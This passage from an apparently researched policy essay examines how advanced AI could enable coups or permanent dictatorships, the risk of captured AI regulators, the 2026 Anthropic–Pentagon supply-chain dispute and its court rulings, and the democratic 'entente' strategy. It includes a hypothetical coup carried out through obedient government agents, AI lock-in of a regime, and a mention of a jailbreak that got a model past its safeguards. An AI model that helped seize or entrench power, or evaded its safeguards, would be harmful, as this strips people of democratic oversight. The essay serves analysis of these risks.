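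These figures are mostly guesses, as nonplus admits. They aren't comparable with 80,000 Hours' estimate of below 1% for lasting totalitarianism, because that estimate doesn't assume superintelligence and because two dozen people could control the future without running a totalitarian regime. The ranking of routes is more useful than the numbers, since it suggests that an elected government is both the main protection against a coup by a company and one of the most likely places for a coup to start.

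### How a coup might happen in an established democracy

Suppose a rich country with a president, a legislature and a constitutional court begins to replace clerks with AI agents. The agents are cheap and make fewer mistakes than the clerks. Each takes instructions from its department, and the president's office can override the department in an emergency. A few legislators want the agents to refuse illegal orders, but lawyers can't agree on how an agent would recognise one, so the law omits this requirement.

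The army automates next because a rival country is doing so. Human officers still command the new drones, but a small office under the president manages the software and decides whose commands it accepts. The generals object, and the president correctly replies that a foreign power might bribe or hack a general.

Three years later the president narrowly loses an election, announces that foreign AI has corrupted the count, and postpones the handover of power. The constitutional court rules within a day that this is illegal. In the past, thousands of people would each have had to decide whether to obey the court or the president, but government departments now use agents, which are following the emergency instructions. The agents stop paying the court's staff and lock several generals out of the army's systems. Drones surround the legislature, supposedly to protect it.

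Millions of people go on strike. That has brought down governments before, but the power stations and tax offices keep running without the strikers. Some army units remain loyal to the constitution, but they can't tell how many others do, and most of them wait.

The president in this story needed only control over who could give the machines instructions, not a secret loyalty or a superintelligence, and gained that control through legal decisions that had sensible reasons behind them. The best chance to prevent the coup came when the legislature was arguing about the software, years before anybody had a reason to suspect the president.

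The president in this story could fail at several points. The agents might have come from two companies with different rules about whom to obey, or their developers might have trained them to refuse. A country that automated its army slowly would also still have plenty of soldiers, and South Korea's president failed within hours even with a whole army.

### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

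The online essay *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. On this view, liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and a superintelligence would end that balance even if it did exactly what its operators wanted.

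In the essay's example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, trains the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sent the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence could defeat it, and if Congress ordered the agency to hand over the system, the agency could refuse. Democracy would survive only if the person in control chose to allow it.

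According to the essay, democracy might still survive if AI improved slowly, many people controlled it at every stage, and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the one before it. But the essay doesn't recommend spreading AI widely, because that would make accidents and misuse more likely.

In the other exception, the superintelligence protects democracy and refuses orders that would violate people's rights. The law could require developers to train it that way and to let outsiders inspect the training. But if nobody can talk the system out of defending democracy, then nobody can correct its designers' mistakes about what democracy requires. It might even prevent people from replacing today's democracy with something better.

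Tests of present models are slightly encouraging. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far models will help users to shift power, reports that Piedrahita and colleagues found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders. But the models, including models developed in the United States, became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin. Because their commitment to democracy weakens when the language changes, it can't be relied on during a coup.

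The essay's main argument depends on one system being stronger than everything that could oppose it, and no company has such a system today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But she argues that the same gap could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the second company reaches that point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken thirty months. The second company then speeds up as well, so the leader has only a short time to make its advantage permanent. How fast research accelerates therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knows what that rate will be.

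Control of AI chips is more concentrated than control of AI models. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. Three companies can check one another, but all three are American, so a president who could give them orders would control most of the world's AI compute. Having several strong AI systems protects a democracy only if the people who control them can refuse to cooperate with each other.

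One reader of the essay also objected that government officials would see DARPA's success coming and take over first, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not use it to seize power. Government intervention would stop a rogue programme manager, but it would also put the superintelligence under the president, where nonplus sees most of the risk. The comparison with the bomb is weaker still, because a bomb can't arrest judges or collect taxes, so Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of people to help him rule.

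The argument is also stronger for one country than for the whole world. To end democracy in the United States, the person in control would have to overcome American institutions. The "de facto global dictatorship" predicted in the essay would also require overcoming other countries that have nuclear weapons and their own AI. In several recent wars, the United States had overwhelming military superiority but still couldn't govern the places it occupied. Loyal AI systems might supply the administrators and police it lacked, but they would first have to defeat the other countries without provoking a nuclear war.

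The essay is right that a democratic constitution offers little protection from whoever controls a system that nothing else can resist, but it doesn't show that such a system is the default outcome. Even if the system's owners left American democracy alone, most people would have no say in what the owners did because, as one reader pointed out, more than 95% of the world's population isn't American.

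### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes ended largely because successors relaxed them. AI could remove the need for a successor. 80,000 Hours describes a ruler who leaves an AI system in charge of the army, the police and surveillance, with instructions to continue the ruler's policies for ever. The regime could keep copies of the software in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed, much as computers already correct errors in stored data.

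AI could also solve the regime's enforcement problem by replacing police officers and censors who might refuse orders. The regime could test each system before using it, and have some systems watch for inventions at home or abroad that might threaten its rule.

A lock-in could ruin the future even if it eventually ended. The philosopher Toby Ord counts even a temporary dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. If people could recover fully afterwards, he would call it a dark age.

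Goldstein and Salib object that the main technical study of lock-in, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, assumes a "dominant institution" that nobody can challenge militarily or economically. No institution in history has had that power. Goldstein and Salib think the important question is how one could gain it, and that elections, rights and divided powers exist largely to prevent this. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a group of democracies would knowingly create such an institution. It is less reassuring about a coup, whose leaders act without others' agreement, or about a dictatorship that already dominates its own territory and has nuclear weapons to keep others out.

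Lock-in also depends on solving alignment thoroughly. A ruler who leaves everything to an AI system has to be certain that it will interpret instructions correctly in unforeseen circumstances, with nobody left to correct it. A dictator who got this slightly wrong would lose control of the system instead. Some dictators might therefore keep human officials, who could change their minds.

### A flawed democracy and an established dictatorship

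Someone who accepts all these warnings can still strongly prefer that a democracy hold advanced AI. The democracy might become a dictatorship, but an authoritarian regime already has a ruler whom voters can't remove. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that the democracy has a 30% chance of becoming a dictatorship and the authoritarian regime has a 10% chance of becoming free. The chance of ending up with a dictatorship that has advanced AI is then 30% if the democracy holds it and 90% if the authoritarian regime does. The two would be equally dangerous in this respect only if the democracy were 90% likely to fall.

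If the default is a long contest between several developers and governments, the difference between a democratic and an authoritarian holder remains large. If superintelligence ended democracy by strong default, the first figure might be close to 90%, and it would hardly matter who built it. Even then, a democracy would have a better chance of using either of the essay's exceptions. Its legislature can require companies to open their training to inspection, and its citizens can complain when the president's office asks for control of the army's software. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models became public, which would be much less likely in China.

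The record of democratic backsliding supports both sides. *The Dictatorship Problem*, a forum post on the rise of authoritarian politicians, cites studies showing that populist leaders stay in office much longer than others and rarely lose elections once in power. In most countries, a large minority of voters or even a majority approves of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections. But Nemitz told Hendrix that Poland and Hungary had both returned to the democratic mainstream. Poland's governing party lost power in 2023 after eight years, and Hungary's in 2026 after sixteen. Both governments had weakened the courts and much of the press, but voters could still remove them, which voters in an established dictatorship cannot do.

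Historians could improve the estimate by sorting failed coups according to what stopped them. If most failed because soldiers hesitated, automating the army would remove a democracy's main protection. More of that protection would remain if they failed because banks, foreign governments and the plotters' own allies refused to cooperate. Researchers could also compare backsliding governments that have automated their civil services with those that haven't, and see which still lose elections.

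The contracts that governments are already signing for military and administrative AI offer earlier evidence of the risk. Each contract has to settle who can change the system's instructions and whether the system must refuse illegal orders. A democracy that gives one office the power to change the instructions, and keeps the terms secret, runs a higher risk than its constitution would suggest.

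## Can a democratic government turn AI oversight against its own citizens?

An elected government could turn AI oversight against its citizens indirectly, by pressuring the companies whose models people use for news and advice, or by forcing those companies to drop their limits on what the state may do with their software. In 2026 the United States government tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two such limits. No AI regulator existed, so the government used laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

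### How a government could capture an oversight regime

Suppose a legislature worried about engineered viruses passes a law requiring a licence to train very capable AI models. A new agency may refuse a licence if a model poses an "unacceptable risk to the public". The legislators leave that phrase undefined so that it also covers dangers nobody has foreseen. Ten years later, a president who dislikes what chatbots say about the economy appoints a new head of the agency. The new head decides that persuasive criticism of the government is an unacceptable risk, and doesn't need the legislature to amend the law.

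The agency might be able to punish a company without refusing it a licence, just by reviewing its application slowly. A company that has spent billions on chips loses money every week it waits, and it has no decision to challenge in court. Its competitors will notice whose applications go through quickly.

American broadcasters have been subject to this kind of discretion, because they need licences and the law requires the regulator to consider the "public interest". In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, Richard Nixon told his aides that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months several groups, some with ties to Nixon, were trying to take over the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The Post kept both stations and carried on reporting, but its share price fell sharply.

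A government can also keep its interpretation of a law secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency used this to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The agency argued, as Patel explains in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, that all the records were relevant because some of them might prove useful one day. A secret court accepted this, and the programme ran for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Until then, anyone could read the statute, but hardly anybody outside the government knew how officials interpreted it. In 2015, about nine years after the secret court first approved the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it.

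An AI agency would have a better excuse for secrecy than most regulators, because people might learn how to misuse a model from a public explanation of why it is dangerous. A company that thinks the agency has treated it unfairly could sue, but American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. An agency whose job is to prevent catastrophes could describe nearly all its decisions as national security matters.

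### Patel's case against an AI regulator

Patel can't imagine a regulator built on the usual concepts of AI risk that would-be despots would not abuse. His March 2026 essay lists some of those concepts: "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", which roughly means loss of control. Because the terms are so vague, he thinks a law built on them would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". He gives three examples:

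- A model tells its users that the administration's tariff policy is misguided. The government calls it deceptive and manipulative, and forbids the company to release it.
- A model refuses to help with mass surveillance, and the government calls it a threat to national security.
- A company gives a model its own sense of right and wrong, so that it won't help prosecute the president's political enemies or carry out unconstitutional military orders. The government bans the model as an autonomy risk.

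The autonomy example is the most worrying, because a system that refuses illegal orders could help prevent a coup, yet a regulator would have a plausible reason to ban it. Patel writes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and a system that disobeys its operators on moral grounds can look much like one that is slipping out of control.

He accepts that regulation could do some good. Safety measures cost money and slow a company down, so each company has a reason not to adopt them unless its competitors do too. He also thinks some regulation is inevitable. But he admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't be a huge temptation for anyone who wanted to control a society run on AI.

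As a more modest alternative, Patel proposes that governments ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws that limit what the state itself may do with it. Companies would be free to give their models different values, and users would choose among them. Patel compares AI to industrialisation, which made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible. Free countries responded by restricting particular weapons rather than giving the state control of every factory.

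Patel's alternative, banning particular uses of AI, has an advantage over licensing. A prosecutor has to prove in open court that somebody broke the law, while an agency can withhold a licence by not responding to an application. But a ban works best when a potential offender fears punishment. It would do little about a system that escapes human control without anybody intending it, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to start a pandemic. These are the dangers that most worry supporters of oversight, and enforcement would often come too late to prevent them.

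Patel also predicts abuse more confidently than his evidence supports. American agencies have worked under loose phrases like "public interest" for most of a century, and though presidents have sometimes abused them, the country has stayed a democracy. Patel could reply that no president had as much to gain from controlling television as a future one would have from controlling AI. That is plausible, but nobody can test it in advance.

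Legislators could make the law more precise. An official would find it hard to twist a limit on the compute a company may use for training into a rule about tariffs. But such a limit goes out of date as training gets cheaper, so the legislature has to keep amending it or let the agency use its judgement.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Patel wrote his essay in response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited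 using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

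On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with the company. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

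The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He warned that if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out he would "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have included business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

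On 2 March, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote the memo that justified the designation and called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, many afraid of being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

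### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
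| What the government may do | keep the supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems | bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
| Court | federal trial court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported that she called them "Orwellian" and "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In her final ruling in August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allows.

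The evidence for the designation was weak. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason not to. Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage, since it had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude and later discussed how to work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

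In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), however, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas.

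Both incidents look minor in Lin's account. The refusals she describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The trouble over the operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

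The appeal depended on what "manipulate" means. Anthropic said that the 2018 law was about hostile states and other people with bad intentions. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean roughly operating or controlling something skilfully, for any reason, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that openly tells the Pentagon what its product won't do can be a supply chain risk.

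Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

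The different wording of the two laws may explain why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The Pentagon had given Anthropic contracts even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority thought the refusal was the cause. Henderson didn't address this question, because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

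The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the Pentagon, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public criticism. The majority's history is good evidence that campaigning alone would not have done so. But the memo's complaint about the press and the breadth of Hegseth's post both suggest that a quiet refusal might have had milder consequences. The post barred the Pentagon's other suppliers from unrelated business with Anthropic, which a buyer doesn't need to do just because it doubts a product. That broader ban was part of Lin's case, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law.

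The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

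### Hypocrisy, power and elected authority

Many supporters of AI regulation took Anthropic's side, and the investor Marc Andreessen accused them of hypocrisy, writing that everybody who had been in favour of "government control of AI" was now against it. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcaster at 80,000 Hours who has called for more government oversight of AI for years, replied that people can care about how a government uses a power as well as who has it. Someone may want the fire chief to be able to close streets in an emergency and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

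Andreessen's phrase also treats two kinds of AI control as one. Supporters of regulation had asked for oversight that could make developers prove their models were safe. The Pentagon wanted more operator control, so that it could use Claude for anything lawful. Giving it that control would not make any model safer for the public.

So the charge of hypocrisy fails, but people who want a regulator still have to answer the charge that they are imprudent. In Wiblin's example, the citizens who gave the fire chief power over the streets should have considered what a corrupt chief would do with it. Patel praises Anthropic's refusal but thinks the company is similarly naive to campaign for regulation that would give the same government more ways to pressure it.

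Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, thought Anthropic was naive to resist. Amodei had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concluded that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the government to attack it.

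Wiblin accepts much of this as a prediction about how powerful people behave, but says it doesn't make their behaviour right. He also doubts that the fear Thompson describes motivated the Pentagon. A government that thought AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would want rules for the whole industry, protection against Chinese spies and new legislation from Congress. The US government instead punished a single company over a contract and signed deals with its competitors.

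Patel rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because a bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of uses throughout the economy. The Pentagon also didn't have to coerce this company to get the technology, because it could have gone to half a dozen others. His answer is convincing for now, but it would be weaker if one company pulled far ahead of the rest.

Events have partly supported each side. When Wiblin recorded his reply on 25 March, he thought Anthropic might soon win an injunction, which it did the next day. He hoped the case would set a precedent that protected the whole industry from coercion, but since September the appeals court's precedent has favoured the government. Still, Anthropic has survived, and some federal agencies began using Mythos in April. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that a state must crush any company that sets conditions.

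Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the most serious argument for the Pentagon. He asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. Even a term banning the targeting of civilians raises difficult questions about who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a supplier can enforce that term, an unelected executive has a say in the answers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more practical version of the point, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

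Patel and Wiblin accept that this could justify ending the contract. Patel says he would probably have refused the deal if he had been Defense Secretary. No army can safely depend on a service that a private supplier can shut off. As an example, Patel imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's satellite internet whenever Musk decided that Congress hadn't authorised a war.

Wiblin replies that Anthropic didn't have such a switch, because its contract prevented it from suddenly cutting off the military. He adds that the Pentagon soon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. If so, the Pentagon can't have found them intolerable. However, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If Amodei was right, the two contracts' safeguards differed in substance,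 and the Pentagon had a real reason to prefer OpenAI's.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans said AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their products as said the military should use them however it wants. Luckey could answer that democracies make military policy through elections, not opinion polls. Wiblin's better argument is that living in a democracy includes the freedom to refuse work you think is wrong. An elected government can decide what its army does without having the power to make every citizen help.

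Luckey's argument that elected leaders should decide how the army uses AI is a case for legislation. Congress could ban mass surveillance of Americans with AI, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude it. A ban would protect people better than a contract because it would apply to every supplier and to the government's own software. It would still depend on officials reading the law honestly, which they did not do with the word "relevant". Until Congress acts, the people deciding what counts as lawful are mostly the ones who want to use the software.

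### How much does the dispute prove?

The dispute shows that an elected government was willing to use national security powers to coerce a company that had refused its terms. Nobody involved denied that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it went much further, threatening the company's unrelated business and warning of "major civil and criminal consequences". The dispute also supports the claim that whoever inherits a power can use it for other purposes. Congress passed the 2010 law because it was worried about attacks on military computer systems, and the Pentagon's instructions two years later said the danger came from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". By 2026 a different administration was using that law against an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

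But the government did all this without an AI regulator. Patel lists other ways a president could put pressure on an AI company, including permits for the power stations that data centres need, antitrust cases, and contracts with the companies that supply its chips and funding. A president would still have all of these without an AI agency. An opponent of regulation therefore has to show how much more coercion an agency would make possible, and that can't be worked out from the Anthropic case.

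Supply chain laws cover what the government and its contractors buy, so even under Hegseth's broadest order, Anthropic could have kept selling Claude to anyone who did no business with the military. A licensing agency could have stopped the company from releasing new models to anyone. A captured regulator could therefore probably do more to a company that refused its demands than the dispute suggests.

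Legal independence might not prevent this. Patel expects that the kind of agency Anthropic wants would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress made partly independent of the president. Both are on Lin's list of agencies that complied after Trump's post. The day after the post, the nuclear regulator turned down a request to authorise Claude and said its use was "strictly prohibited", and the securities regulator told staff to remove Claude from an internal site. Office software matters much less than the safety of a power station, so officials might resist harder over a licence. Still, neither agency seems to have waited to find out whether the order was legal.

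The dispute is weaker evidence about what would happen to ordinary citizens, because the government coerced a company and the court records don't show that the Pentagon had a plan for mass surveillance. The Pentagon maintained that such surveillance was already illegal. If there had been a plan, one company's refusal would not have protected people for long. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough to monitor camera feeds by 2028, and the government could run those without anyone's permission.

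An American judge stopped the broadest measures within a month, but the exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force since March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court refused to suspend it in April, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to the finances of one company. Anthropic could afford months of litigation in two courts. A small company that got a quarter of its income from defence contractors might have given in during the first week, and the public might never have heard about it.

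The judges' backgrounds offer limited reassurance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted that Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao. Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who dissented. One case is too little to show whether judges would side with the president who appointed them in a dispute over an AI licence.

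If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading, the government will need evidence of deception or sabotage before it can use the 2018 law against a supplier. If the September ruling stands, an American company can qualify as a national security risk by openly building a product that won't do something the Pentagon wants. That is close to Patel's example of the model that won't help with surveillance, and it would be the law even though Congress hasn't created an AI regulator.

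## Should democracies try to control advanced AI before authoritarian states do?

Dario Amodei, who refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, also wants democracies to have the most powerful AI in the world, including military AI. He worries about what elected governments might do with it, but he worries more about the Chinese Communist Party. People who share that fear often want to limit what China can buy, and some also oppose limits on what American companies can build.

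### The entente

Amodei called his strategy an "entente", or alliance, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would try to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, according to a passage that MIT physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The coalition would secure its own supply chain, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst enemies did better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

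That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more urgent version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could match human experts by 2027 and then improve itself rapidly. A lead of even a year or two might then give one side the kind of military advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thought American labs guarded their research so badly that China could steal it and erase their lead, and he expected the US government to end up running the effort to build advanced AI itself.

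Amodei restated the case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He compares powerful AI to 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in one country. He doubts that other countries could defend themselves if that country's military controlled them and nobody else had anything similar. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attack, because powerful AI might be able to find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Other defences, such as drones that shoot down drones, would need AI about as good as the attacker's. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader might pull further ahead until nobody could catch up.

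Amodei thinks a balance of power wouldn't remove the danger, because the world could divide into blocs that can't conquer each other but can each crush dissent at home, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats because China has a strong AI industry, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second and also lists AI companies. He compares a democracy's AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it.

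By June 2026 the entente had become a set of proposed policies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that members share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

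### From fear of China to rules at home

A country can protect its lead by going faster itself or by slowing its rival, which is the aim of export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

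Fear of China becomes an argument against regulation when it is combined with a wish to develop AI faster. If Chinese developers are six months behind and a safety rule delays American models by six months, the lead disappears. Thiel's complaint that the Pope was helping China relied on the same idea. Amodei uses it to oppose a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first.

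But he doesn't use it against regulation in general. His June proposals included compulsory testing of the most capable models, and a government power to block any that pose unacceptable risks in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control. He wants democracies to have a lead partly so that they can adopt such rules without falling behind. Denying China chips would give them more time to build AI carefully. Aschenbrenner likewise thought a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work at the most dangerous moment. People who cite China as a reason to reject every domestic rule keep the goal of a lead but leave out the precautions it was meant to allow.

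Anthropic argues that a close race is the worst situation for safety. Amodei told the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are evenly matched, both will rationally keep pushing ahead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that companies would skip tests to release models sooner and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

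Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with the companies that would lose their chips. Tegmark makes a similar point about "scaling quickly", noting that tobacco and oil companies also found inventive arguments against regulation. Both points are reasons to check how large the lead is and how safety rules would affect it, though neither shows that the strategy is wrong.

### How much of the lead would safety rules use up?

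The United States is far ahead by most measures of compute. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

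The gap between the models is much smaller. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026. If compute needs halve every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, having one eleventh of the compute would put China about 28 months behind. China is doing better than that partly because it has more compute than its own factories can supply. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Chinese labs also use distillation, which means training their models on answers collected in bulk from American ones.

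When Anthropic published its paper, US law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed part of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Anthropic thinks ending both the evasion and the distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

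Scott Alexander used the compute gap to answer the claim that safety rules would hand the race to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race With China* (2025), he argued that the rules under discussion would cost companies a very small share of what they spend on training, while decisions about selling chips to China could change the balance far more. The eight-month figure gives a rough way to compare them, starting from an 11-to-1 advantage:

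| Policy (invented examples) | New ratio of compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules use up 2% of American compute | 10.8 to 1 | about a week |
| Safety rules use up 20% of American compute | 8.8 to 1 | about two and a half months |
| Chip sales double China's compute | 5.5 to 1 | eight months |

On these assumptions, someone who opposes a testing requirement because of China should object much more strongly to selling China chips. But the table covers only rules that use up compute. A mandatory waiting period delays a company no matter how many chips it owns.

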